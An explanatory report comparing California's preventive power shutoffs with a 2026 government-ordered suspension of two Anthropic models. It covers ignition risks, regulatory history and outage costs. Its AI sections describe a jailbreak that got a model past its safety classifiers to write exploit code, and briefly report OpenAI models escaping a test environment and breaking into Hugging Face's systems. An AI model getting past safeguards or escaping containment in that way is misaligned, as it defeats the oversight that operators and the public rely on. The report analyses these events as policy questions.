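# Suspending a Widely Used AI Service Before Harm Occurs, Compared with Preventive Power Shutoffs

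## What it means to suspend a service in advance

Preemptive suspension means deliberately switching off a working service that people rely on, to prevent a harm that has not yet happened. The fullest record comes from California, where electric utilities cut power in dry, windy weather so that their lines cannot start a wildfire. The state calls this a Public Safety Power Shutoff, and a more general name is preventive power shutoff. Companies that run AI models faced a similar choice in June 2026, when two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, went offline worldwide for 19 days.

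### How a power line starts a fire

Many overhead power lines are bare wires, insulated only by the air between them. If something bridges that gap, current jumps across as an arc hot enough to melt metal. Wind can cause this by swinging two wires together, which engineers call conductor slap. The wires then throw sparks and molten metal onto whatever grows below. Crews who patrol the line afterwards often find no trace and log "No problem found", according to *Avoiding Conductor Slap*, a guide from EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute. A branch lying across two wires can also feed an arc several feet long. The engineering paper *Distribution feeder caused wildfires* (2025) describes a slower process, in which current leaks over a dirty or broken insulator until the wooden crossarm catches fire.

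A wire that breaks and falls is especially dangerous because fuses and circuit breakers can miss it. They react to a surge of current, which a wire touching the ground may not draw. According to Texas A&M's *How Do Powerlines Cause Wildfires?*, they miss up to 30% of cases in which a single live wire breaks and falls. The wire then keeps arcing, often for tens of minutes, until a customer calls to report an outage.

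Strong wind also brings down poles, and the risk climbs steeply with wind speed. San Diego Gas & Electric had built about 90% of its overhead lines to withstand 56 miles per hour. It estimated that its sturdier grade of wooden pole would have 30 to 68 failures per million poles at 60 mph, and about 2,700 to 9,800 per million at 90 mph. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates the state's private electric utilities, published those figures in *Decision Granting Petition to Modify Decision 09-09-030 and Adopting Fire Safety Requirements* (2012). The CPUC thought the figures were somewhat too high, partly because they assume the wind always strikes square-on, but accepted that the risk rises exponentially.

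Cutting the power keeps a fallen wire from arcing in dry grass, but branches still fall and poles still snap. In October 2003, for example, Southern California Edison cut off about 4,000 customers for 26 hours around Idyllwild, where bark beetles had killed many trees. Before restoring power, Edison inspected the lines and found fallen trees on them in six places.

Edison counted Idyllwild as a catastrophe averted. That may be right, but nobody can say whether any of the six trees there would have started a fire. Most damage to power lines doesn't start one. In two windstorms between 2000 and mid-2011, San Diego Gas & Electric's equipment failed 149 times and reportedly ignited three fires, about one for every fifty failures. Those three fires burned more than 207,000 acres.

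The same imbalance appears statewide. Electrical equipment has historically caused fewer than one in ten reported wildfires but roughly half of the most destructive ones, as the commission noted in *Decision Adopting Deenergization (Public Safety Power Shutoff) Guidelines* (2019). Strong winds both break power lines and spread the fires that result.

### From refusal to mass shutoffs, 2009 to 2019

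Edison had started its 2003 programme on its own initiative and obtained the commission's authorisation later. The first real test of the idea came after fires in Southern California killed 17 people and destroyed thousands of buildings in October 2007. San Diego Gas & Electric's lines were suspected of starting three of the worst fires. In December 2008 the company asked the commission to approve a standing plan to cut power to high-risk areas whenever wind, humidity and vegetation dryness crossed set levels.

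The commission refused in *Decision Denying Without Prejudice San Diego Gas & Electric Company's Application* (September 2009). It began from a "strong presumption that power should stay on". To overcome that presumption, the company had to show that shutoffs would reduce the total number of wildfires in dangerous weather and that their benefits would outweigh the harm to the people cut off.

CPUC's *Review of SDG&E's Power Shut-Off Plan* argues that a shutoff might not reduce the total number of fires, a point the company had not answered. People without electricity light candles, lanterns and camp stoves, and start generators. Cutting power to 90,000 residents for a day would add tens of thousands of flames in the worst fire weather. Power lines caused only about 3% of wildfires in Southern California, so a small rise in fires from other sources could offset the number prevented by the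 shutoff.

This reasoning relied heavily on the number of fires, which can be a poor measure of damage. According to the company's own data, its lines had been involved in 13 wind-related fires since 2003. Ten of those fires burned a total of 145 acres, and the other three caused nearly all the damage.

The commission had better evidence on the second test. San Diego Gas & Electric had worked out when its plan would have applied in earlier years. The plan would have shut off power on 14 days in eight years, for an average of 13 hours, and prevented three fires, one of which had covered a single acre. It would not have stopped the Witch Fire, which started near the town of Ramona at 12:35 p.m. on 21 October 2007, because Ramona would not have lost power until 8:58 that evening. Automated calls telling residents to evacuate went out at 9:14, after the power would have been cut.

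Opponents, including telephone companies, water districts and disability advocates, also questioned the company's motive. They argued that the plan would lower the one fire risk the company might have to pay for and raise others it would not. The Los Angeles Times' *PUC rejects San Diego utility's plan to turn off power* reported that the chairwoman of the county's Board of Supervisors called the plan "a diversion from the real problem", which she saw as the company's failure to make its lines safe.

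Although the commission had refused a plan for preventive shutoffs, it had not forbidden them. State law requires utilities to run their systems safely, and the commission interpreted that duty as allowing a shutoff in an emergency, subject to its review afterwards. The company and two of the commission's divisions then disagreed about what counted as an emergency. The company proposed shutting off power when gusts passed 56 mph. The divisions replied that state design rules required the lines to withstand at least 91 mph, so any shutoff below that speed would be unreasonable.

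In April 2012 the CPUC declined to impose the 91 mph floor, but it held that, as a general principle, power should stay on even in winds above 56 mph. The company could cut power only as a last resort, when it reasonably believed there was an "imminent and significant risk" of live lines falling onto dry vegetation. It had to warn customers where feasible and explain the shutoff in a report within ten business days.

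Those rules applied to one company until July 2018, when the commission extended them to every private electric utility after the destructive fires of 2017. It also began requiring utilities to report any shutoff they warned people about but did not carry out. *Decision Addressing the Late 2019 Public Safety Power Shutoffs* (DeAngelis, 2021), a proposed ruling by one of the commission's judges, recounts this history. On 30 May 2019, the commission issued fuller guidelines on whom a utility must notify, in what order and with what information. California's Supreme Court later called these guidelines binding in *Gantner v. PG&E Corp* (Liu, 2023), though DeAngelis specifies that some were mandatory and others left room for discretion.

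By then Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), whose equipment investigators had linked to fires in 2017 and 2018, was expanding its use of shutoffs. It cut off power to 60,000 customers in October 2018, according to ABC7 News' *PG&E Outage*. PG&E (2020) told the commission that it had widened its programme for the 2019 season to every line crossing a high fire-threat area, including the high-voltage transmission lines that feed many local ones.

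Between 2 October and 26 November 2019, the three largest utilities carried out 13 shutoffs. They cut power to 2,153,906 customer accounts, according to DeAngelis, who counts an account again each time it lost power. An account is usually a household or a business, so the number of people was larger. Nearly 77,000 of the accounts served someone who depended on electricity for medical needs. PG&E accounted for about nine-tenths of the total, and its biggest shutoff, which began on 26 October, affected 967,700 accounts in 30 counties. The smallest of the 13 shutoffs, by Edison, affected 49 accounts.

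CPUC's *October 2019 PSPS Events* records that the commission called PG&E's executives to an emergency meeting on 18 October and opened an investigation on 13 November. The commission later fined the company, largely for failing to notify and inform customers. But in May 2019 it had approved PG&E's wildfire plan, which included shutoffs. DeAngelis concedes that going into 2019 the commission had not yet addressed widespread use of the measure. It had developed its rules around a utility that cut power rarely and in small areas.

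### The parts of an AI service

Like electricity on its way to a house, a request to an AI system passes through several switches. The *model* is a very large file of numbers produced by training, and it does nothing until somebody loads it onto chips in a data centre. The *provider* is the company that runs the model and sells or gives away access to it. Some people use the provider's own app, while others connect their software to the model through a programming interface, or API.

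Many businesses never deal with the provider. They reach its model through a *reseller*, which is a cloud company or other platform. Other firms build *products* on the model, such as a coding assistant or a tool that writes up a doctor's notes. The people who use a product may not know which model it uses.

Each of these parties can suspend all or part of the service. A provider can stop serving a model altogether, or only in its app, in one country or for one kind of request. A reseller can drop the model from its catalogue, which cuts off only its own customers. If the reseller runs the model on its own machines, the provider may need the reseller's help to suspend the model completely. A product's maker can turn off one feature or move it to a different model.

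A suspension made further up the chain reaches more people, and whoever makes it is likely to know less about them. The maker of the doctor's tool knows that its users are seeing patients, while the provider may see only a stream of requests from one large account. No one can centrally suspend an open-weight model, because anyone can download a copy and keep it running for as long as they want.

### What counts as a preemptive suspension

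A stoppage is a preemptive suspension if it meets four conditions. First, someone decides to stop the service. Second, the service is working, meaning users are getting what they ask for. Third, the purpose is to prevent a harm that has not happened yet. Fourth, people rely on the service, so they lose something as soon as it stops. The effect is worst for *dependent users*, the people and organisations that suffer real loss because they have no ready substitute.

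An ordinary outage fails the first condition because nobody chose when it would happen or could have given notice of it. Power can go out when a car hits a pole, an animal touches a live wire or lightning strikes, and an AI service can go down when software crashes in a data centre. Users may see the same dead screen as they would in a deliberate suspension.

The second and third conditions need more care. In the proceeding that led to the 2012 rules, Edison told the commission that it routinely shuts off a line when debris hits it or a tree touches it. Such a line is already failing, so shutting it off is an emergency response. A provider that pulls a model because it is showing customers one another's conversations is likewise stopping a harm in progress. By contrast, a model with a known *jailbreak*, a way of prompting it that gets past its safeguards, still answers its ordinary users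 as well as before, just as a sound power line still delivers current in a gale.

Closing one customer's account is deliberate and often preventive, but everyone else keeps the service. It is a *partial restriction*, a limit on some users, uses or features while the rest continues. Retiring an old model is also different, because providers do it for commercial reasons, to save money or free up chips for a newer model. Customers who built on the old one may lose a good deal, but the date doesn't depend on a hazard, so the provider can give as much warning as it chooses.

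Withholding a release takes nothing away from existing users. On 28 September 2026, CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar". People who had hoped to use the model missed out on its benefits, but no workplace or hospital had come to depend on it.

Pauses in training also don't interrupt the service the public uses. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had halted parts of its training for two weeks, after its models escaped a test environment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Work on products for customers continued, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI wrote that November in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had paused again from 20 September to 1 October,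 after a research model gained limited internet access.

The direct losses from the August pause fell on OpenAI, which made a strict rule practical. Under the procedures Forlini describes, safety staff must stop the training run if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an automatic alert is false. The same rule applied to a service with millions of users would cut all of them off whenever staff could not rule out an alert in that time.

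A utility preparing for a windstorm faces that harder form of the problem. It must weigh a certain, immediate loss, borne mostly by others, against a harm that may never come. A *false alarm* is a suspension for a danger that would not have caused harm, and a *missed hazard* is a danger that causes harm because the service was left running. After a shutoff, as at Idyllwild, it may be impossible to know whether it was a false alarm or prevented a disaster. California is useful for thinking about AI because its utilities have faced this choice many times, in public, and have had to account in writing for what they did.

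## The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The AI suspension is much less well documented than California's shutoffs. It happened once and quickly, and much of the government's side comes from unnamed officials quoted in news reports. The dates are well established, but the government and Anthropic gave conflicting accounts of the reasons.

### Three days on the market

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group in Project Glasswing, a programme that lets trusted organisations use Anthropic's strongest models to find and repair software flaws. Fable 5 was for general use and ran with *safety classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block those they classify as dangerous.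 Anthropic had set the classifiers strictly enough to block many harmless requests too, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

The reason for the caution was that a model that finds software flaws for people who want to repair them can also find them for attackers. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic reported around the time of the release that a Mythos-class model could turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working attack within hours, and sometimes minutes, instead of the weeks it used to take.

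Anthropic had also warned at launch that no safeguard was likely to be perfect. It distinguishes a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, from a narrow one, which unlocks something specific. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that its own staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before the release. None had found a universal jailbreak.

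Within days, researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, with at least $13 billion in the company, and also resells its models. It told Anthropic about the finding first.

Accounts differ on how the finding reached the government. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on Thursday 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else, and that they sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. *A warning from Amazon* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said instead that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Jassy reportedly told Bessent that the hacking abilities of all the leading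 models, including those from other companies, were a concern. At least five other companies also contacted senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

An official told Axios that the administration spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. But a source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern Time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details.

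The written directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The Commerce Department had never before treated access to an AI model as an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

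The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., while Anthropic's other models kept running.

### The return

Anthropic's senior technical staff flew to Washington that weekend. On Sunday more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. By Tuesday 16 June the talks had stalled, according to Herrera and Nolan.

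A US official later said in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) that Anthropic arrived wanting to show that it had already resolved the problem and was only fine-tuning its changes. The National Security Agency (NSA) disagreed, as did the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models. Anthropic made further fixes, and the heads of the agencies involved approved them one after another.

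On Friday 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and government agencies, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported. He reserved the right to change the list at any time and did not mention Fable 5. So for several days Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was back in use while the heavily guarded Fable 5 was still off. For Mythos 5, the government was also relying on protection from a list of named users, which a product open to the public cannot have.

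Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported that Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of the risks. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier against the reported technique. It had also agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and address them, according to the German broadcaster DW. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, at first through Anthropic's own products. It had been unavailable for 19 days, about six times as long as it had been on the market before the suspension.

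### The government's case

Lutnick warned in his letter that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The letter gave no evidence of this danger, and Anthropic complained that it had received no specifics.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave a fuller explanation on X the next day. He said that a partner trusted by both sides had found the jailbreak, and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei replied that the flaw wasn't serious and refused, and the government then "reluctantly" imposed the controls. Sacks charged that Anthropic, which had always put safety first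 in its public statements, had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety".

Other officials took the same position anonymously. One told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and had released the model anyway. This complaint is weak by itself because it applies to every AI company. Helen Toner, who runs a security research centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, said in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* that nobody can fully fix jailbreaks and that the government should expect similar weaknesses in OpenAI's and Google's models.

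The complaint is stronger if Fable 5's safeguards blocked more dangerous capabilities than other models' safeguards did, because the same flaw would then matter more in Fable 5. An administration official argued roughly this to Axios, saying that the government did not regard other models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set.

*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported on 13 June that the administration had acted partly because it also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The report relied on one unnamed source. It was unclear which group this was, how it had gained access or how the White House had found out. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls.

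Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban* cites a Washington Post report based on two anonymous White House officials. According to the Post, Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that were to receive Mythos, many of them abroad, and the administration had approved it. The company then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. The Post also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

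Other outlets identified the firm as SK Telecom, which denied any link with China. It had seven employees in China and earned about $1.9 million there in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*, though affiliates of its parent group have large Chinese interests. Anthropic had cut off the carrier's access at the White House's request, before the order of 12 June. Semafor later linked its own report about China to SK Telecom. If that is right, the "China-linked group" was an approved customer that had already lost access before the models were suspended.

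The two worries call for different remedies. A better classifier can fix a jailbreak in Fable 5, but it would not stop a suspect organisation in Project Glasswing, which would use Mythos directly and need no jailbreak. The remedy there is to remove the customer. Neither worry obviously requires banning every foreign national from using either model. The reports about the NSA suggest another reading, in which parts of the government already wanted tighter control of Mythos and Amazon's finding gave them an opportunity. That would explain the breadth of the order, but this reading also relies on unnamed officials.

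Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Sacks denied that this played any part in the suspension, but the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, wrote on X that every passing day proved the Pentagon right to have thrown the company out. Hegseth did not issue the order, so his remark is weak evidence of a motive, but it made the official denial harder to believe.

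### Anthropic's reply, and its test of other models

Anthropic's first argument was about procedure. It had worked with the government on testing before the launch, and people close to the matter told The Irish Times that agencies within the Commerce Department itself had approved Fable 5 for release. A source close to the company made a weaker claim to Axios, that Anthropic had notified the government several times and the government had not objected. Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe releases through an open legal process based on technical facts, but it did not think this order met those conditions.

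A person close to the company also denied that it had refused to resolve the issue. This contradicts Sacks, though both sides may have been describing the same conversation. Security experts told The Irish Times that a flaw of this type would take weeks of research to fix, so withdrawal was the only way to meet a 90-minute deadline. Amodei argued that the finding was too minor to justify withdrawal, which officials could have taken as a refusal to do anything. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said the quarrel would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access.

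The company's main argument was that the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new. On 12 June it described the vulnerabilities in the demonstration it had reviewed as few, minor and already known, and said that other public models could find them without any bypass. In the following weeks it tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report:

| Task in Amazon's report | Models that could do it, according to Anthropic |
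|---|---|
| Identify the same vulnerabilities | Many weaker models, among them Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them | Every model tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 |

OpenAI makes the GPT models, and the Chinese company Moonshot makes Kimi. Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's own small, cheap models, so its presence on the list suggests that the exploit was not difficult.

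Anthropic is a party to the dispute and had strong reasons to want this result, because its newest product was off the market while it prepared to sell shares to the public. It published the names of the models and the outcome, but not how many attempts each model needed or how much help it had. Anthropic also mentioned only the vulnerabilities in its 12 June statement and added the exploit code in its 30 June post.

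Still, the result is plausible, and inventing it would have been risky because Amazon and the government both had the report and could have repeated the test. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it and told Axios that the government's reaction seemed "way out of line" with its contents. She thought the researchers had asked for the kind of help that people defending software need from any AI model. Her assessment is an expert's reading of the report, not a repeat of the test, and Anthropic chose to consult her.

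If the result holds, switching off Fable 5 did almost nothing to keep the material in Amazon's report away from attackers, who could get it from models that stayed online. But the test measured only what the model produced on that occasion, and the government could reply that the next attempt might get more out of it. Somebody had got past the safeguards within days, and Anthropic had called the underlying model better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts.

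Anthropic replied that this technique could not have gotten far past its safeguards. Its classifiers block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and the company said every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 fell within that margin. It added that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. This is Anthropic's account of CAISI's findings, and it seems to conflict with the US official's statement that CAISI found the first fixes inadequate. Both can be true, since safeguards may be strong overall even if one flaw was poorly fixed.

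Anthropic therefore has the stronger argument about what the jailbreak produced. But a comparison with weaker models cannot show whether a determined attacker could have used the jailbreak, or something like it, to reach the model's full abilities.

### What the government knew

The largest gap is the evidence officials had on 12 June. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but came from "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". Asked whether the export-control bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). Other departments did not review the order, and Kessler said that no such review was required.

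A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was clear the issue needed attention. Neither account gives a result or a date. Jassy spoke to Bessent on Thursday, and by Anthropic's account the 90-minute demand came at 1 p.m. on Friday. Unless officials had seen Amazon's findings earlier, they had about a day at most to test the jailbreak before the demand. They may have relied on older knowledge of what the model could do, or on intelligence they could not publish.

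On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the missing facts in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026). They asked which technical evaluations the order was based on, who had carried them out, and whether the department had held other companies' models to the same standard. They also asked whether it had invited Anthropic to pause or repair the model voluntarily, and whether it had shown the company the facts behind its concern. A dated answer to that last question would do much to settle the dispute between Sacks and Anthropic.

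There is also no public evidence that anyone used the jailbreak to do harm. Nolan wrote that, according to Semafor, the government suspected a China-linked group had used the jailbreak Amazon discovered. Albergotti's Semafor report, however, describes suspected access to Mythos, which is a different claim. Anthropic wrote on 12 June that nobody had told it of a jailbreak that led to a harmful result.

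### Whose suspension it was

The shutdown was a preemptive suspension, though not a clear-cut one. Fable 5 was working normally for its users when it went offline. The stated purpose was to stop foreign intelligence services from exploiting it, and no one has shown that they had already done so. If officials really believed that a Chinese group already had Mythos, the order was partly a response to something already happening. Anthropic described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but after three days few of them can have built much on it. Customers still suffered real losses, though probably smaller ones than if the same order had come a year later.

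It is harder to say who made the decision. Formally, Lutnick ordered a partial restriction aimed at foreign nationals, and Anthropic shut the models down completely because it could not tell which users were foreign. But Amodei called Lutnick that evening after realising that the letter in effect meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to the US official who spoke to Axios. If so, the government chose a complete shutdown and Anthropic only carried it out.

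In June 2026 the government wanted the service off and the company argued for leaving it on, whereas in California the utility wanted to cut the power and the commission presumed that it should stay on. The incentives were also reversed. San Diego Gas & Electric's critics suspected it of using shutoffs to avoid paying for fires, at its customers' expense. Anthropic stood to lose revenue every day its models were down, which gave it a reason to understate the danger. The officials would have been blamed for an attack but bore little of the loss from a false alarm.

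## What preventive power shutoffs cost, and who pays

Michael Wara, who directs a climate and energy policy programme at Stanford University, estimated that a single shutoff in October 2019 cost households $65 million, according to News Sniffer's *California power outages could cost region more than $2bn, some experts say*. Adding small businesses raised his estimate to $2.5 billion, so their losses made up about 97% of the total. Wara left out large businesses because the utility PG&E was cutting off mostly suburbs, countryside and steep terrain.

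Customers who sued PG&E in the Gantner case also asked for $2.5 billion, but their claim covered several shutoffs that autumn. They had a strong incentive to ask for a large sum, and the case ended before any court examined the amount.

Two other independent estimates fall inside Wara's range. Catherine Wolfram, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated the cost at about $1 billion, based on roughly 100,000 megawatt-hours of electricity that customers went without, according to ExpertFile's *Economic cost of PG&E blackouts estimated at $1 billion*. That is about $10 per kilowatt-hour, the electricity a small heater uses in an hour. The Manhattan Institute (2020), a think tank that opposed the shutoffs, estimated $846.9 million to $1.69 billion for 9 to 12 October, or roughly $1,100 to $2,300 for each of the 750,000 customers it counted.

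Wolfram pointed out in ExpertFile's *Experts available* that even the highest cost estimates came to less than a thousandth of California's yearly output. When a reporter for Bisnow's *Why NorCal's Shut-Off, Fire Cost Are So Hard To Quantify* looked for a total, state and federal officials weren't sure whose job it was to keep one.

### The value of lost load

Economists often base such estimates on the *value of lost load*, the monetary loss to customers for each unit of electricity they don't receive. The price of electricity substantially understates this loss, according to Wharton's *Addressing the Social Costs of De-Energizing Power Lines to Reduce Wildfire Risk*. For example, replacing the food in a full freezer costs much more than running the freezer for a day.

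Warner, Callaway and Fowlie (2025), in *Dynamic Grid Management Technologies Reduce Wildfire Adaptation Costs*, set a separate value for each of four kinds of PG&E customer. One kind is the *medical baseline customer*, a household registered as needing electricity for medical equipment or a medical condition. Their figures allow a simple calculation. Suppose 1,000 customers lose power for 24 hours, in the mix that PG&E's fire-prevention outages typically affect:

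| Customers | Number | Average use per hour | Value per kWh | Loss in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary households | 850 | 0.8 kWh | $3 | $48,960 |
| Medical baseline households | 50 | 0.8 kWh | $100 | $96,000 |
| Small businesses | 90 | 1.9 kWh | $25 | $102,600 |
| Medium and large businesses | 10 | 23 kWh | $15 | $82,800 |
| All | 1,000 | | | $330,360 |

The loss is about $330 per customer. The electricity not supplied would have cost about $5,500 in total at the average California household price of around 20 cents per kWh. Ordinary households make up 85% of the customers but only 15% of the loss. For a shutoff of 750,000 customers, the estimated loss is about $250 million a day.

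Estimates of what a shutoff costs depend heavily on the dollar value assigned to lost power, and researchers disagree about that value even for an ordinary household. At $3 per kWh, a household loses about $58 in a day without power. Gorman and Callaway (2024), in *Do notifications affect households’ willingness to pay to avoid power outages?*, estimated about $10 per kWh, which raises the loss to $192. Southern California Edison assumes $250 per customer for each shutoff and considers that consistent with studies of a family home without power for 24 hours. Warner and colleagues tested raising and lowering their values by a third, which is far too little to cover this range.

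Gorman and Callaway got their figure by asking 2,120 Californian households what monthly fee they would pay for a year to avoid two 40-hour outages in the fire season. The average answer was $78 a month, but the median was $10. At least a quarter would pay nothing, while the top 5% offered $300 or more. A small group therefore raised the average, either because they had a lot to lose or because they were willing to name a large amount in a survey that didn't require them to pay it. People promised one or seven days' notice offered 10 to 20% less than people promised none, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

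The method also treats every hour without power alike. But food keeps for a while before it spoils, and a medical battery works until it runs out. Warner and colleagues acknowledge that they ignored how long an outage lasts and whether customers expected it. Horing, Sue Wing and Lisk (2023) say in *Economic Consequences of Wildfire Adaptation* that surveys are a poor guide to long outages over large areas. A business that still has power can lose money in such an outage because its suppliers have closed.

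The $100 figure for medical baseline households is the weakest in the table. Warner and colleagues assumed it, on the reasonable ground that these customers have more at stake. It works out to $80 for an hour without power, whether the household has a spare battery or someone in it is about to run out of oxygen.

### Medical equipment and hospital visits

Southern California Edison's largest shutoff gives some idea of the harms that the cost figures represent. Between 2 and 17 January 2025, during the windstorms and fires around Los Angeles, Edison cut power to 363,196 customers in eight counties, including 11,740 medical baseline customers and 6,800 critical facilities. The California commission requires utilities to report every complaint after a shutoff, and Edison's *Public Safety Power Shutoff (PSPS) Post-Event Report* (2025) lists 7,168.

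The largest specific group, 2,751 complaints, concerned how often the power went off and how long it stayed off. Another 826 concerned health and safety. These covered difficulties for medical baseline customers, lack of access to medical help or clean water, crashes at dead traffic lights, and homes that became too hot or too cold. Most of the rest were about poor information or general hardship, such as lost food, lost income and missed school. In her proposed ruling on the 2019 shutoffs, DeAngelis faulted the utilities for not properly weighing harms like these before cutting power.

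The most serious harm is the loss of power to home medical equipment, because backup batteries generally last less than 12 hours. An oxygen concentrator, which extracts oxygen from room air for people with weak lungs, often has a battery life of three to four hours. The median California shutoff between 2013 and 2019 lasted 86 hours. Wilner, Jones-Ngo and colleagues (2026) report these figures in *Co-exposure to planned power outages and wildfire PM2.5 and acute healthcare utilization*, which they describe as the first study of how preventive shutoffs affect healthcare use.

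Wilner and colleagues used records of emergency department visits and unplanned hospital admissions among California adults over those seven years. They checked whether each patient's postal area was in a shutoff on the day of the visit or admission, and on the other days in that month that fell on the same day of the week. If shutoffs had no effect, they should be about as common on the days patients went to hospital as on the comparison days. Because the method compares patients with themselves on other days, lasting differences between people, such as age, income and smoking habits, largely cancel out.

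On days when a shutoff affected more than 593 customers in a postal area, the odds of a visit for breathing problems were 6% higher (95% confidence interval 2% to 11%). The odds of a visit for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting lung disease whose sufferers often need oxygen at home, were 29% higher (15% to 44%). When a shutoff coincided with a moderate rise in wildfire smoke, the odds were 16% higher for breathing problems and 37% higher for COPD than on days with neither. Wilner and colleagues found no increase in visits for heart disease or psychiatric conditions, and no effect from smaller shutoffs.

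The COPD result is persuasive because it is what one would expect from the equipment problem. But shutoffs happen on dry, windy days, when dust might also send people with bad lungs to hospital, and the study adjusted for temperature but not for wind. Other errors could hide harm. Wilner and colleagues knew which postal areas had lost power but not which homes, so they counted as exposed many people who still had power. They also left out children and anyone who died without reaching a hospital.

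It is also odd that longer shutoffs showed no clear effect, since batteries run down with time. Nearly all the shutoffs may have been long enough to outlast a battery. Or harm may depend on how much of a neighbourhood loses power, since people would naturally turn to pharmacies, clinics and neighbours that still have it.

### Colorado, December 2025

Losses from a shutoff are hard to separate from losses caused by the storm that prompted it. In Colorado, the utility Xcel Energy deliberately cut off power to about 49,900 customers on 17 December 2025 and 67,000 on 19 December, according to Boulder Reporting Lab. Some neighbourhoods lost power both times, so the two figures overlap. Other customers lost power because wind broke the lines, with one gust reaching 112 miles per hour. The Colorado Sun reported that more than 100,000 homes and businesses were without electricity.

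One of them was a café, the Jamestown Mercantile, in a mountain town of 230 people. Its owner, Rainbow Schultz, had lost $8,000 in an earlier shutoff and was running down supplies before this one. Xcel then told Schultz that Jamestown wasn't on the list, so Schultz stocked up as usual. The power went out anyway, about $12,000 of food spoiled, and the café lost five days of business.

Boulder Reporting Lab attributed the Jamestown café's lost food to the shutoff, but Xcel says that Jamestown was outside the shutoff area and lost power because of storm damage, according to The Colorado Sun. If so, the café would have lost its food even if Xcel had cut off nobody. Some customers inside the area would also have lost power without the shutoff, because the wind would have brought down their lines. In January 2025, Edison's crews found more than 70 cases of damage on lines the company had already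 switched off. The cost of a shutoff is only the loss beyond what the storm would have caused, so an estimate that counts every hour without power overstates it.

This also affects the surveys by local business groups. About 300 employers responded to the Boulder Chamber, reporting an average loss of $25,000, and nine of them lost more than $100,000 each. The Golden Chamber of Commerce counted nearly $2 million in losses across 100 businesses. By the values in the table above, a small business would lose about $5,700 in five days, less than a quarter of the Boulder average. Those values are probably too low for a restaurant or shop in the week before Christmas, and the businesses with the largest losses were probably also the most likely to answer.

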